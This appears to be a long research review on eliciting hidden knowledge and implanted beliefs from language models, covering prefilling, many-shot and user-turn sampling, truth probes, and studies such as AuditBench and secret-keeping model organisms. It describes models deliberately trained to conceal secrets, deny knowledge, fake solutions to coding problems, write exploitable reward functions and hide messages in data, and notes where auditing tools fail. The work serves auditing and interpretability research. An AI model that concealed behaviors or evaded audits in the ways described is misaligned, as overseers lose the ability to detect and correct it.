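Suppose an assistant starts an answer about printers with "The more reliable brand is" once in 1,000 tries and, when it does, names Kestrel 76% of the time. Ordinary sampling would produce "The more reliable brand is Kestrel" about once in 1,300 answers. An evaluator who prefills the opening gets it in every answer and can measure the 76% directly. Prefilling works best when post-training has mainly changed how answers begin, which is plausible because refusals and noncommittal replies can usually be recognized from their first few words. It will recover less of the pretrained belief if post-training has also changed what follows the opening.

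In *many-shot prompting*, the evaluator puts a series of questions and answers before the real question. In the printer example, these might be twenty blunt comparisons of kettles and bicycles. The model tends to continue the pattern, and the evaluator measures how much its answer about printers changes. Under the persona selection model, the examples may act as evidence that the speaker is an opinionated character. The answer may also change simply because a long prompt is unlike the short conversations that make up much of the model's post-training.

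*User-turn sampling* has the model write the user's next message. Fine-tuning usually trains a model only on the assistant's words, so the model may withhold something only when it writes as the assistant. For example, after the assistant declines to compare printers, the model might write a user reply saying they will buy the Kestrel anyway. But post-training can also affect what the model writes as the user, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote user messages with coin-toss results that favored the model's preferred task.

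With *plain text continuation*, the evaluator removes the chat format and gives the model the start of a document to continue, such as the first lines of a magazine review of office printers. This method comes closest to the form of the pretraining documents. Praise for Kestrel would show that the weights still carry the preference, but it would be weaker evidence of what the assistant will recommend, because the model is writing as a reviewer.

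### Prompts that create what they seem to reveal

If an answer begins by praising Kestrel's reliability, nearly any model will go on to give reasons, whether or not it ever read a planted document. Methods that ask a model to describe its own hidden behavior can also produce answers that don't reflect its training. An introspection adapter (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Introspection Adapters*) is a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model report what its fine-tuning taught it. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried one on seven models with known hidden behaviors and one model with none. With the adapter, the models described some of the behaviors reliably. For the behaviors they missed, they described a wrong one more than 95% of the time, in fluent and specific reports that an evaluator who didn't already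 know the answer could have believed.

As with any search for hidden content, the remedy is to run the same prompt on a control model. The table adds one more invented prompt to the printer example and shows how often each finished assistant favors Kestrel.

| Prompt | Seeded | Control | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 56% | 50% | 6 | 0.24 |
| Answer begins "The more reliable brand is" | 76% | 52% | 24 | 1.07 |
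| Answer begins by praising Kestrel | 97% | 96% | 1 | 0.30 |

An experimenter who looked only at the seeded model would choose the last prompt, since it draws the planted claim 97% of the time. But it does almost the same to the control. To measure what an opening reveals beyond the direct question, the experimenter compares how much each model's score rises:

E = (S_prefilled − S_direct) − (C_prefilled − C_direct).

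For the neutral opening, E is (76 − 56) − (52 − 50), or 18 points. Each percentage is based on 400 answers, which gives E a standard error of about 5 points, so the effect is clear. For the leading opening, E is (97 − 56) − (96 − 50), or −5 points. It is negative only because both percentages are close to the 100% ceiling, since the gap between them in log-odds is about the same as for the direct question.

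A prefill can also fail for reasons unrelated to the content. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between pairs such as indie and blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text that argued for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier reply. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written everything attributed to it, it identified 9 to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. In about a quarter of trials with inserted reasoning, and 12% of trials with an inserted start to the answer, it returned to its usual choice without identifying the insertion. If a strong model doesn't continue a prefill, it may have recognized that it didn't write the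 text, so the failure is weak evidence that the content is gone.

The same experiment suggests a better check for planted preferences. All eight models tested by Wang and colleagues abandoned inserted text far more often when it opposed their usual choice than when it matched. In the printer experiment, the experimenter could therefore add an opening that favors Dunmore. If the seeded assistant goes back to recommending Kestrel more often than the control does, the opening can't have created that preference.

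### Assistants trained to keep a secret

For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues fine-tuned three kinds of assistant to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it:

- The Taboo model, based on Gemma 2 9B, gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The word was "gold", "moon" or "flag", and it never appeared in the training data.
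- The User Gender model, also based on Gemma 2 9B, answers questions about matters like iron intake as though the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man). Asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender.
- The Secret Side Constraint model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows an instruction hidden in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish. The instruction is in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model won't decode it for the user.

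The researchers asked each model for its secret and passed the reply to a smaller auditor model, along with the output of one elicitation technique. The auditor had one guess at the word or gender and five at the instruction. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses for the word and gender. For the instruction, it gives a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the best guess matched the real one.

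| What the auditor received | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Many-shot prompt | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| Sampling at high temperature | 1.6 | 23.0 | 59.8 |
| Noise added to activations | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Tokens most similar to activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
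| Sparse autoencoder, feature tokens | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Prefilled answer | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| User-turn sampling | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The *logit lens* converts the activations at a middle layer into the tokens they would predict if that layer were the last. A *sparse autoencoder* splits activations into many separate features, for which researchers have written short descriptions.

The gender result is the most convincing because it averages the scores of two versions of the model, one that treats the user as a woman and one that treats the user as a man. An opening that always drew the answer "female" would score 50%, so a score above 95% must reflect what each version had learned. The hidden-instruction result needs more caution because the original Llama model can already decode some Base64, and prefilling may partly have brought out that ability.

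Cywiński and colleagues ran a control for the internal methods by extracting the same information from the models before fine-tuning. When they asked the Taboo model for ordinary hints, the logit lens raised the auditor's success rate from 42% to 84%. Information from the original Gemma model misled the auditor, whose success rate fell to 19%. The internal methods did much worse when the researchers asked the Taboo model for the word outright. The researchers attribute this to the model being able to refuse such a request without using the secret, so its activations at that moment may not contain the secret.

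Prefilling failed on the secret word because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed that English token. Prefills that drew out the word in another language were notably more successful. A prefill measures the probability of certain words, and a model may still hold the content even when it has become very unlikely to write those words.

Results also depended heavily on the opening. The researchers tried ten for the gender model, all worded to introduce the answer. On the questions they used to choose among them, the best opening produced the right gender 88% of the time, while five were about as accurate as chance. An evaluator who tried only one could easily have concluded that the model had no hidden knowledge.

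### Facts that post-training suppresses

The secrets in that study came from a single round of fine-tuning. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies a case that bears more directly on whether pretrained beliefs persist. When asked about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, models from Chinese developers often refuse to answer or give false accounts, but they occasionally answer correctly. They presumably learned the facts in pretraining and were later trained to withhold them.

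The researchers wrote 90 questions on twelve such topics and used GPT-4.1 mini to compile more than 1,500 facts that good answers might contain. They had another model score each answer for accuracy and completeness from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 mini's own answers scored 94.

| Way of asking | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3-VL 8B | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 42.8 | 17.2 | 15.3 | 27.1 |
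| Prefilled answer | 53.4 | 23.1 | not tested | not tested |
| User-turn sampling | 37.9 | 15.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Sixteen examples in the prompt | 66.1 | 25.8 | 76.9 | 50.5 |
| Plain text continuation | 62.9 | 34.8 | 82.6 | 75.6 |

These results are strong evidence that ordinary questions can greatly understate what a model retains from pretraining. With ten answers pooled per question, DeepSeek-R1 correctly gave 26% of the facts in its usual manner and 92% after sixteen examples. The prompts are unlikely to have created this content, since an opening can push a model into naming a printer brand but can't supply the year a particular dissident left the country. A control matters less when the content is specific and evaluators can check it against outside sources, which they can't do for preferences or character traits.

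The ranking of the techniques changed, however. User-turn sampling, the best method for finding secrets in the 2025 study, did worse than asking an ordinary question. The smaller Qwen model usually ended the user's message before it contained anything informative. The larger one tended to finish the message and then write a reply, which was still censored. Prefilling helped only moderately. Casademunt and colleagues got their best overall results from plain text that set up a commentary on a censored AI system and then asked for an unbiased system's answer. The models' continuations also contained falsehoods, though these were often labeled as the censored system's answers.

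Research in 2024 found that many-shot jailbreaks grew stronger as the prompt grew longer. But in Cywiński's 2025 study, a many-shot prompt showing an assistant betraying confidences had almost no effect, even though its roughly 8,000 tokens filled Gemma's whole context window. Casademunt's much shorter prompts, which contained the model's own correct answers to unrelated factual questions, worked well. Their effect on Qwen3 32B peaked at sixteen examples and was weaker at thirty-two. If each example simply multiplied the odds of an honest character, as in the simplest version of the persona selection model, the effect should not have declined.

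In a control, the researchers replaced the factual examples with random chat, and the answers still became noticeably more honest. They suggest that filling the context with earlier conversation weakens the refusals, perhaps because the censorship training used mostly single exchanges. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole improvement to the factual examples, even though the facts that the answers revealed were real.

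### Searching for an unknown behavior

In these studies, the auditor or experimenter knew what kind of secret to look for. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues tested whether an investigator can find a behavior without that hint. They gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of fourteen hidden behaviors. Some show in many conversations, such as flattery, self-promotion, deferring to mistaken users, encouraging emotional attachment, growing steadily more peppy, and defending the dignity of inanimate objects. Others need a particular topic or task:

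- withholding information from users who might harm animals
- favoring Russian interests in policy discussions
- arguing against AI regulation
- praising everything that Anthropic researchers do
- inventing citations on AI safety
- faking solutions to impossible coding problems
- writing reward functions with exploitable flaws
- hiding messages about AI welfare in synthetic data

For each of 14 behaviors, the researchers trained one set of models on example conversations and another on 40,000 documents describing the behavior. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised training on answers that revealed nothing or a method called KTO, which also penalized answers that did confess. These combinations produced 56 models.

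The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could set system prompts and chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. With ten guesses, the agent could sometimes succeed by luck, especially when the fault was a common one like flattery, so the comparison with the agent that had no extra tool is more informative than the raw success rate.

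That agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding simple versions of prefilling, user-turn sampling or text completion made no real difference (34.5 to 35.0%). The agent often used them poorly. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, and it often prefilled answers with words the model would have written anyway. The researchers then added a second model that wrote a varied batch of 20 or 100 prompts at a time. Success rose to 58.0% for text completion, 53.2% for user-turn sampling and 51.6% for prefilling.

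User-turn sampling was especially good at finding the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. When the tool had the model write user messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then checked how the model treated people from other companies. On the models given supervised training not to confess, the investigator identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, while the agent without extra tools rarely did.

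Tools that read or changed activations helped less. On models that had learned from documents and been trained with supervision against confessing, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on the corresponding models taught with conversations, and lowered success on the KTO models. One tool, which pushed activations toward honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing system, also lowered overall success slightly, to 30.9%, partly because the agent kept testing ideas from the transcripts instead of exploring.

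The gains depended on how the model had learned the hidden behavior. Text completion with batches of prompts succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the document-trained models, which had learned from the same kind of text that the tool gives them to continue. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool improved success by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore showed that these techniques can find unknown behaviors, but mainly in models trained on text similar in format to the prompt.

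### Test models that are easier or harder to read

Differences between behaviors can make it hard to isolate the effect of training. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues varied the training while keeping the strength of the behavior nearly constant. A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to have a certain behavior so they can test ways of finding it. The team trained 61 model organisms from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when a conversation turns to military matters.

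They used seven training methods. Six added the quirk to a finished assistant through example conversations, documents or DPO, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh repeated the assistant's original DPO stage with some of its data altered to contain the quirk, which is closer to how an unwanted behavior might arise in practice. Almost all the models showed the quirk at a rate within 6 points of the rate for the model trained with the seventh method.

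They then tried four internal methods, including *activation oracles*, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The results varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of those methods changed from one quirk to another. Integrated DPO produced some of the hardest models to interpret. Mixing in unrelated data, which researchers had expected to hide a quirk, lowered the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Training the cake models three times with the data in different orders gave similar results, so the differences between methods are probably not just due to chance.

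The quirks were much harder to find when the researchers trained 96 new models on the answers of the first set, always using a different base model from the teacher's. The oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of cases for these students, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly, although the two groups showed the quirk about equally often. For students of DPO-trained teachers, the rate was 5.6%. The quirks may be harder to find in students because synthetic training data has an unnatural style that leaves an obvious trace in the activations, and students don't pick up that trace from their teachers' ordinary-sounding answers.

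Szablewski and colleagues did not test prefilling or the other prompting techniques, so these figures can't show how often those techniques would fail. The figures do show that a tool can detect a quirk much more readily in one model than in another, even when the quirks are equally strong. A success rate on one kind of test model is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on another.

Realistic models are not always harder to read. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of the OLMo models and found that some training methods had damaged their general abilities. The logit lens recovered quirks better from models that had stayed closer to the original, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between its success and scores on a general knowledge test. Damage can also make ordinary questioning fail. A different set of models had been fine-tuned to follow a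 hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and to answer only yes or no. When the researchers asked one of these models for its reasons, it gave none, while a version they retrained with DPO could explain itself. An evaluator might mistake the lack of an explanation for successful concealment.

### From planted quirks to content learned in pretraining

Most of the test models learned one behavior from a concentrated set of examples at the end of training, while a belief from pretraining may come from a few sentences scattered through billions of documents. Szablewski and colleagues expect content to be harder to detect the earlier it enters training, because its effects mix with everything else the model learns. Their earliest intervention was in the DPO stage, so they have not tested this for pretraining.

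One experiment by Shenoy and colleagues gives limited support for it. They normally train an introspection adapter on many fine-tuned copies of a starting model, then use it on a new copy to find out what fine-tuning added. On two AuditBench behaviors, the model with the adapter described the hidden behavior in 22% and 26% of its answers. When the researchers instead put each behavior in the starting model, so that every copy used to train the adapter had it, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. The models never described the behavior without an adapter, so the adapter still helped, but it worked less well on content that preceded the changes it was trained to report. Both behaviors still came from fine-tuning, though at an earlier stage.

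Pretrained content may be easier to draw out in one respect, because developers seldom train an assistant to deny a preference between printers, whereas the AuditBench and secret-keeping models were explicitly trained against disclosure. The censored models were trained against certain topics, and prompts still recovered most of the facts from DeepSeek-R1. But those facts concern famous events that many documents describe. The result is good reason to expect prompting to recover widely repeated knowledge, but much weaker reason to expect it to recover a claim that made up 0.01% of the training text.

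The format of the prompt probably matters too. Plain text continuation did best on the document-trained AuditBench models and on three of the four censored models in the table. Pretrained content also comes from documents, so plain text continuation is a sensible technique to try first. Minder's seeded models kept their lead outside the chat format, but their persona also showed in ordinary answers, so that test couldn't establish whether plain text would reveal a preference the assistant no longer expresses.

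A more direct test would use the same neutral openings and plain-text prompts on Graf's larger seeded and control assistants. If the small gaps between them in chat format became several times larger with these prompts, ordinary questions would have understated how much of the planted preference remained. The test would need no new pretraining.

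## Testing beliefs by their consequences, under challenge and with truth probes

If a plain-text prompt drew more praise for Kestrel from the seeded assistant than from the control, that would show that the planted text still affects what the model writes, but not that the model takes the claim as true. Slocum and colleagues illustrated the difference by describing to a model a world in which some false fact holds and asking it to answer as if the fact were true. On direct questions, the model repeated the false fact as a believer would. When they also told it to scrutinize its own reasoning, it repeated the fact much less often.

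A model's denial is also weak evidence of what it believes. The censored Chinese models often denied or left out events that they could describe correctly under a different prompt. A direct question is informative only if a model that believes the claim would answer differently from one that doesn't, and post-training can make both give the same answer. It is better to read the model's activations or to test it in situations where it hasn't been trained on what to say.

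### Following a false claim into other tasks

Slocum's group implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The facts had four levels of plausibility.

| Kind of fact | Number | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariffs within days | Nothing the model has read |
| Earlier event | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | News reports |
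| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Cakes bake at 450°F | Basic, widely repeated knowledge |

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs of supporting detail. In the paragraphs about cake, professional bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

They compared three ways of implanting a fact. The first was a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that Claude wrote to be as convincing as possible. The second was AlphaEdit, which changes the weights of selected layers so that a subject (the best temperature for baking a cake) leads to a new object (450°F instead of 350°F). The third was synthetic document finetuning, the training on generated documents described earlier.

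The researchers then gave the models tasks that depended on the fact without asking about it. For the cake fact, they asked for the code for a smart oven, safety protocols for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers.

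Both the prompted and the document-trained models used the false facts in such tasks, though they used the egregious ones much less. The edited models mostly did not use the false facts, and had often picked up only one aspect of the story.

In another comparison, the researchers always used 40,000 training texts but varied how diverse they were. At one extreme, every text paraphrased the same description. Diversity made little difference to how models answered direct questions, but models trained on more diverse texts used the fact far more in indirect tasks. An evaluator who only asked about baking temperatures would have judged the paraphrase-trained model about as convinced as the others.

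The purchase order in the printer example is a test of this kind. But indirect tasks can't distinguish belief from thorough pretense, since the prompted models passed them too.

### Holding a claim under challenge

Slocum's group challenged the models in several ways. In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact. In a third, a second model argued against the false fact over four turns and pointed out contradictions.

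The prompted models often backed down when challenged. One of them defended the false Kansas result at first but eventually conceded that its account was "problematic". The document-trained models held on to most facts, and some argued back with details from their training documents. The egregious facts, including the cake temperature, were again the weakest. One model used an inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Evaluators have good reason to run several tests, because whether that model "believes" the law depends on which test they use.

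Slocum and colleagues gave a document-trained Qwen3 32B up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning on six of the facts, and no method of lengthening the reasoning consistently weakened the false beliefs. In one transcript, the model noted that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. Models switched between the true and false claims partway through their reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. The researchers suspect that current reasoning training doesn't reward a model for questioning what it already takes as settled, and later models may behave differently.

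They also built scenarios in which the false answer would cause real harm, which gave a model that was only pretending more reason to stop. On subtle falsehoods and earlier events, the model told to pretend gave up the false claim much more often than the document-trained model did.

Contrary evidence is a limited test of how firmly a model holds a belief. When a simulated web search returned an account of the true fact, the document-trained models largely abandoned the false one. But a search result supporting the false fact swayed the original model about as strongly, although that model had never been trained on the fact. Both kinds of model were deferring to the search results. A finished assistant may also have learned in post-training to give in to users, so an evaluator needs to know how often it abandons ordinary truths under the same pressure.

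### Training and reading a truth probe

A truth probe avoids the model's answers altogether. The experimenter collects statements with known truth values, runs each through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually at the statement's last token. These numbers form a vector h. The probe assigns each statement the probability

Pr(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w · h + b.

The experimenter trains only the weights w and the constant b. She fits them to make the known labels as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights so that the probe doesn't just memorize its examples. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and s measures how far a statement's activations lie along it.

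Raw values of s are hard to compare between models, or even between prompt formats in one model. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, therefore calibrated them against ordinary statements:

z = (s − μ_F) / (μ_T − μ_F).

Here μ_F and μ_T are the average raw scores of known false and known true statements, so the calibrated score is 0 for a typical falsehood and 1 for a typical truth. In an invented example, suppose these averages are −4 and 4, and the raw score of "cakes bake at 450°F" is −2 before training and 2 afterwards. The calibrated score then rises from 0.25 to 0.75, a *lift* of 0.5. Calibrated scores are not probabilities, so 0.75 does not mean that the model is 75% sure.

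Slocum's group used a stricter rule that needs no calibration. They trained probes on 200 statements about what category something belongs to, such as whether a named airline is a company or an artist. They then tested the probes on pairs of true and false statements about each implanted fact, counting a success only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. Prompting and document training both passed for most facts, but not for the most egregious ones. Passing this test does not guarantee a stable belief, since the prompted models abandoned the implanted facts when challenged.

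In a harder test, they searched for any single direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They used synthetic documents to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts that the documents didn't cover. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

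When a truth probe flags a fact as false, that does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The researchers examined what one such probe responded to and found the expected features for true and false statements, but also unexpected ones for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than web pages do, so the probe may have partly detected their style.

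### Characters with outdated beliefs

Sturgeon and colleagues used probes to test whether a model that speaks as a character adopts the character's beliefs. The question bears on the persona selection model's comparison of a language model to a novelist, because a model may voice a character's claim without treating it as true.

The researchers chose ten historical figures, among them Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light waves. As a control, they wrote another 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They then induced the characters in Llama 3.3 70B in several ways. *Ordinary fine-tuning* used 300 questions with in-character answers. *Character training*, a more thorough method,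 began with a stronger model answering questions according to a short statement of the character's voice and worldview. DPO then trained the Llama model to prefer those answers to its own, and further fine-tuning used self-descriptions written in character.

The comparison model had emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and it gave misaligned answers to 6% of unrelated open-ended questions. Some of the statements for this model denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible, and the rest fell into eleven other categories.

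In the challenge test, the experimenters wrote the false claim as the model's own answer and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the reasoning test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training | Lift in probe score | Claim defended | Claim used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on a character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
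| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the models to speak like the character much more than it taught them the character's beliefs. They identified themselves as the character 98% of the time but defended its false beliefs only one time in seven, often backing down while still speaking in character. They did not back down on everything. When the claim was true and the character would have accepted it, the same models defended it 65% of the time. When the claim was false and the character would have rejected it, they defended it only 0.5% of the time, far less often than they defended the character's own false beliefs, so the character did have a small effect on which claims they defended.

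The table makes the ranking by probe score look more certain than it is. The figure for character training is the rise in probe score for falsehoods the character would accept minus the rise for falsehoods it would reject, not a simple rise, and it was measured at layer 30. At layer 56, where the figure for emergent misalignment was measured, the difference was 0.20. Layer 56 is also more trustworthy, because probes trained on plain text ranked a true chat-formatted statement above a false one 92% of the time there, but failed to separate true from false at layers 24 to 30. Even at the same layer, the two figures come from different statements, one set about atrocities and the other about aether. With that difference, the gap between 0.20 for character training and 0.28 for emergent misalignment is too small to establish that emergent misalignment changes a model's beliefs more.

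A comparison with matched amounts of training data supports the ranking against lighter methods. With about 7,000 examples each, emergent misalignment raised the probe score by 0.44, and fine-tuning on the character of Ada Lovelace raised it by 0.17. In the main experiment, the same number of medical examples raised the score by 0.28, so these figures are probably quite uncertain.

The behavioral results for emergent misalignment are hard to interpret as evidence of belief. The 56% covers all thirteen categories, and the model defended false statements at high rates in every one, including factual controls whose probe scores had hardly moved. It defended true statements less often, at 35%. A model trained to give wrong advice may tend to settle on wrong answers regardless of what it represents as true, which would explain both results. The probe lift for atrocity denial is better evidence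 of a change in belief, because the training data was about medicine and the lift for factual controls was only 0.01.

After character training, models were also 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern facts that their character could not have known. Their probe scores for truths that the character's era rejected fell relative to truths it accepted. Ordinary fine-tuning and prompting produced no clear drop of this kind. A model may therefore adopt some of a character's beliefs when it has learned the character thoroughly, but mostly not when it is only acting the part.

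### When training moves the truth direction

Fine-tuning can change which direction in the activations separates true statements from false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues measured this with the cosine between the probe directions before and after training, which is 1 if the direction hasn't moved and 0 if the two are perpendicular. For emergent misalignment, the cosine was 0.58 in Llama 3.3 70B, an angle of about 55 degrees, and 0.49 and 0.35 in two smaller Qwen models.

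In the simplest case, if true and false statements in the new model differ by a distance d along the new direction, the old probe registers only

d · cos θ = 0.58d.

The old probe then scores every true statement as less true and every false statement as less false, even if the model separates them as well as before. An experimenter could mistake this for a loss of belief. To avoid this error, the experimenter can train a new probe on the fine-tuned model, using ordinary true and false statements, and recalculate the two averages used for calibration.

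Retraining the probe makes the scores before and after harder to compare, because they come from different probes. Sturgeon's group therefore repeated the measurement with the original probe and calibration. For statements denying atrocities, the lift grew from 0.29 to 0.48, so retraining had not produced it. The result for character training varied more with the choice of probe and calibration. At layer 56, it was 0.20 with a retrained probe, 0.04 with the original probe and calibration, and 0.39 with the original probe direction and new calibration. All three values are positive, but they span a tenfold range, so the sign of the effect is much better supported than its size.

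The researchers suggest that the rotation is a sign that emergent misalignment reshapes a model's worldview, whereas role-play only selects a character. They report a cosine of 0.97 for ordinary fine-tuning, but that figure comes from layer 30. At layer 56, the cosine was 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.40 for character training, so character training had rotated the truth direction further than emergent misalignment had. A large rotation may just reflect how much training a model has had. Full post-training involves far more training than any of these fine-tunings, so comparing a base model with its finished assistant will probably require a separate probe for each.

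### What else a probe might detect

A probe learns whatever distinguishes its true examples from its false ones. True sentences also tend to be more plausible, more common and more like typical text, and the probe could rely on any of these instead of truth. The training examples are mostly simple facts, whereas an implanted claim is usually a plausible falsehood, so the probe might rate the claim highly just because it sounds plausible.

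Some of the results on historical characters fit this objection. After ordinary fine-tuning, the falsehoods that the characters would have accepted had an average calibrated score of 0.43. Training had raised that average by only 0.05, so it was about 0.38 beforehand, well above the score of a typical falsehood, even though the model was not playing anyone. Adding 32 biographical facts to the prompt also lowered scores for the character's beliefs by less than it lowered scores for the control falsehoods. In Llama, the difference was 0.88 in raw probe units with facts about the right person and 0.67 with facts about other people from the set, so much of the effect came from having any historical biography in the prompt. In the smaller Qwen model, only facts about the right person had a positive effect.

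The researchers have reasonable replies. Comparing two kinds of false statement on similar topics removes much of the influence of topic and wording. They also trained a separate probe to distinguish statements a character would accept from those it would reject. That probe was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the truth probe wasn't just detecting what the character would say. Probe scores also predicted behavior to some extent. Models with ordinary fine-tuning defended statements scoring one standard deviation above average 27% of the time, and those scoring one standard deviation below 7% of the time. The correlation was only 0.21, so the scores are useful across thousands of statements but a poor guide to any single one.

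For seeded content, the control model removes the most obvious part of the problem. If "Kestrel printers break down less often" sounds plausible, it should sound plausible to both models. But the seeded model was trained on that claim many times in many wordings, so the claim will be more familiar to it and perhaps also more credible. A second control, trained on documents that mention the claim just as often but call it false, could separate familiarity from credibility.

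Such a control might not work as intended. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened belief in the egregious false facts but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones, even though the model could easily recognize the notice when asked about it. Training on chats whose system prompt told the model to pretend did prevent the belief from forming, since the model did not hold the false fact once that prompt was removed. For plausible claims, then, repeated exposure can produce belief even when the text is labeled as false, and there may be no sharp line between familiarity and belief.

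### Belief changes during continued pretraining

*Layer of Truth* tracks how false beliefs form during training. The researchers continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 subjects, varying the share that were false. They defined belief as the sign of the log-likelihood margin between the true and false answers, the same measure that the pretraining studies used for product preferences.

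The rate of false answers mentioned earlier rose from under 10% to over 55% as the share of false statements in the training text rose from 10% to 90% or more. When half the statements were false, 27 to 33% of written answers gave the false version. These proportions don't translate to the open web, because the training text contained only statements about the tested subjects. "10% false" therefore means one false statement for every nine true ones on the same subject.

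Preferences tended to stay level for long stretches of training and then switch within a few checkpoints. With entirely false text, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. Slocum's models typically needed far more, 1 to 5 million tokens, but the tests differ. *Layer of Truth* mostly checks which of two short answers a model favors, while Slocum's figures include a test in which the model reads detailed true and false accounts and must choose between them. An experimenter who tests a seeded model at only one or two checkpoints could easily miss such a switch, or mistake a belief close to switching for a stable one.

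The researchers also used the logit lens to see which answer each layer favored. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the false answers gained their lead mainly in layers 25 to 36, the last third of the network. At the last layer, the false answer led by an average of 7.3 logits (units of log-odds) when the text was entirely false, and by about 1.5 when half of it was false.

They then used *activation patching* to replace the poisoned model's activations at one layer with those of the clean model. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. Because the patched activations came from the clean model, the result shows that the poisoned model's later layers could still turn the right internal state into the right answer. It does not show that the poisoned model could produce that state by itself, so it does not establish that the true belief persisted.

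The new beliefs carried over imperfectly to other languages. Slocum's document-trained models, by contrast, expressed their false beliefs about equally often in English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. Training on diverse documents may have integrated the claim more deeply than training on repeated statements, but the models also differed in size, and the two studies used different measures. Translated questions are easy to add to any set of indirect tests, and they are useful because they share few words with the training text.

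### True beliefs beneath false answers

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model's original true belief remains after the model has learned to say something false. Studies usually test the reverse, whether a model has come to believe a false fact. Of the belief studies here, this one comes closest to testing whether a pretrained belief can persist beneath later training.

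In their main test, they chose 12 facts from recent news for which Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true version. They built two training sets for each false version. For the *instructed* set, they had the model write answers under a prompt that told it to assert the false fact and never admit it was false. For the *immersive* set, the prompt described a world in which the fact was true, along with its consequences, and told the model it knew this. They removed the prompts before training, so both sets contained only questions and confident false answers.

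They then scored new true and false statements about each fact with a truth probe and calculated

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. A large positive value means that the model still represents the true version as truer. A value near or below zero means that the false version has caught up with it or replaced it.

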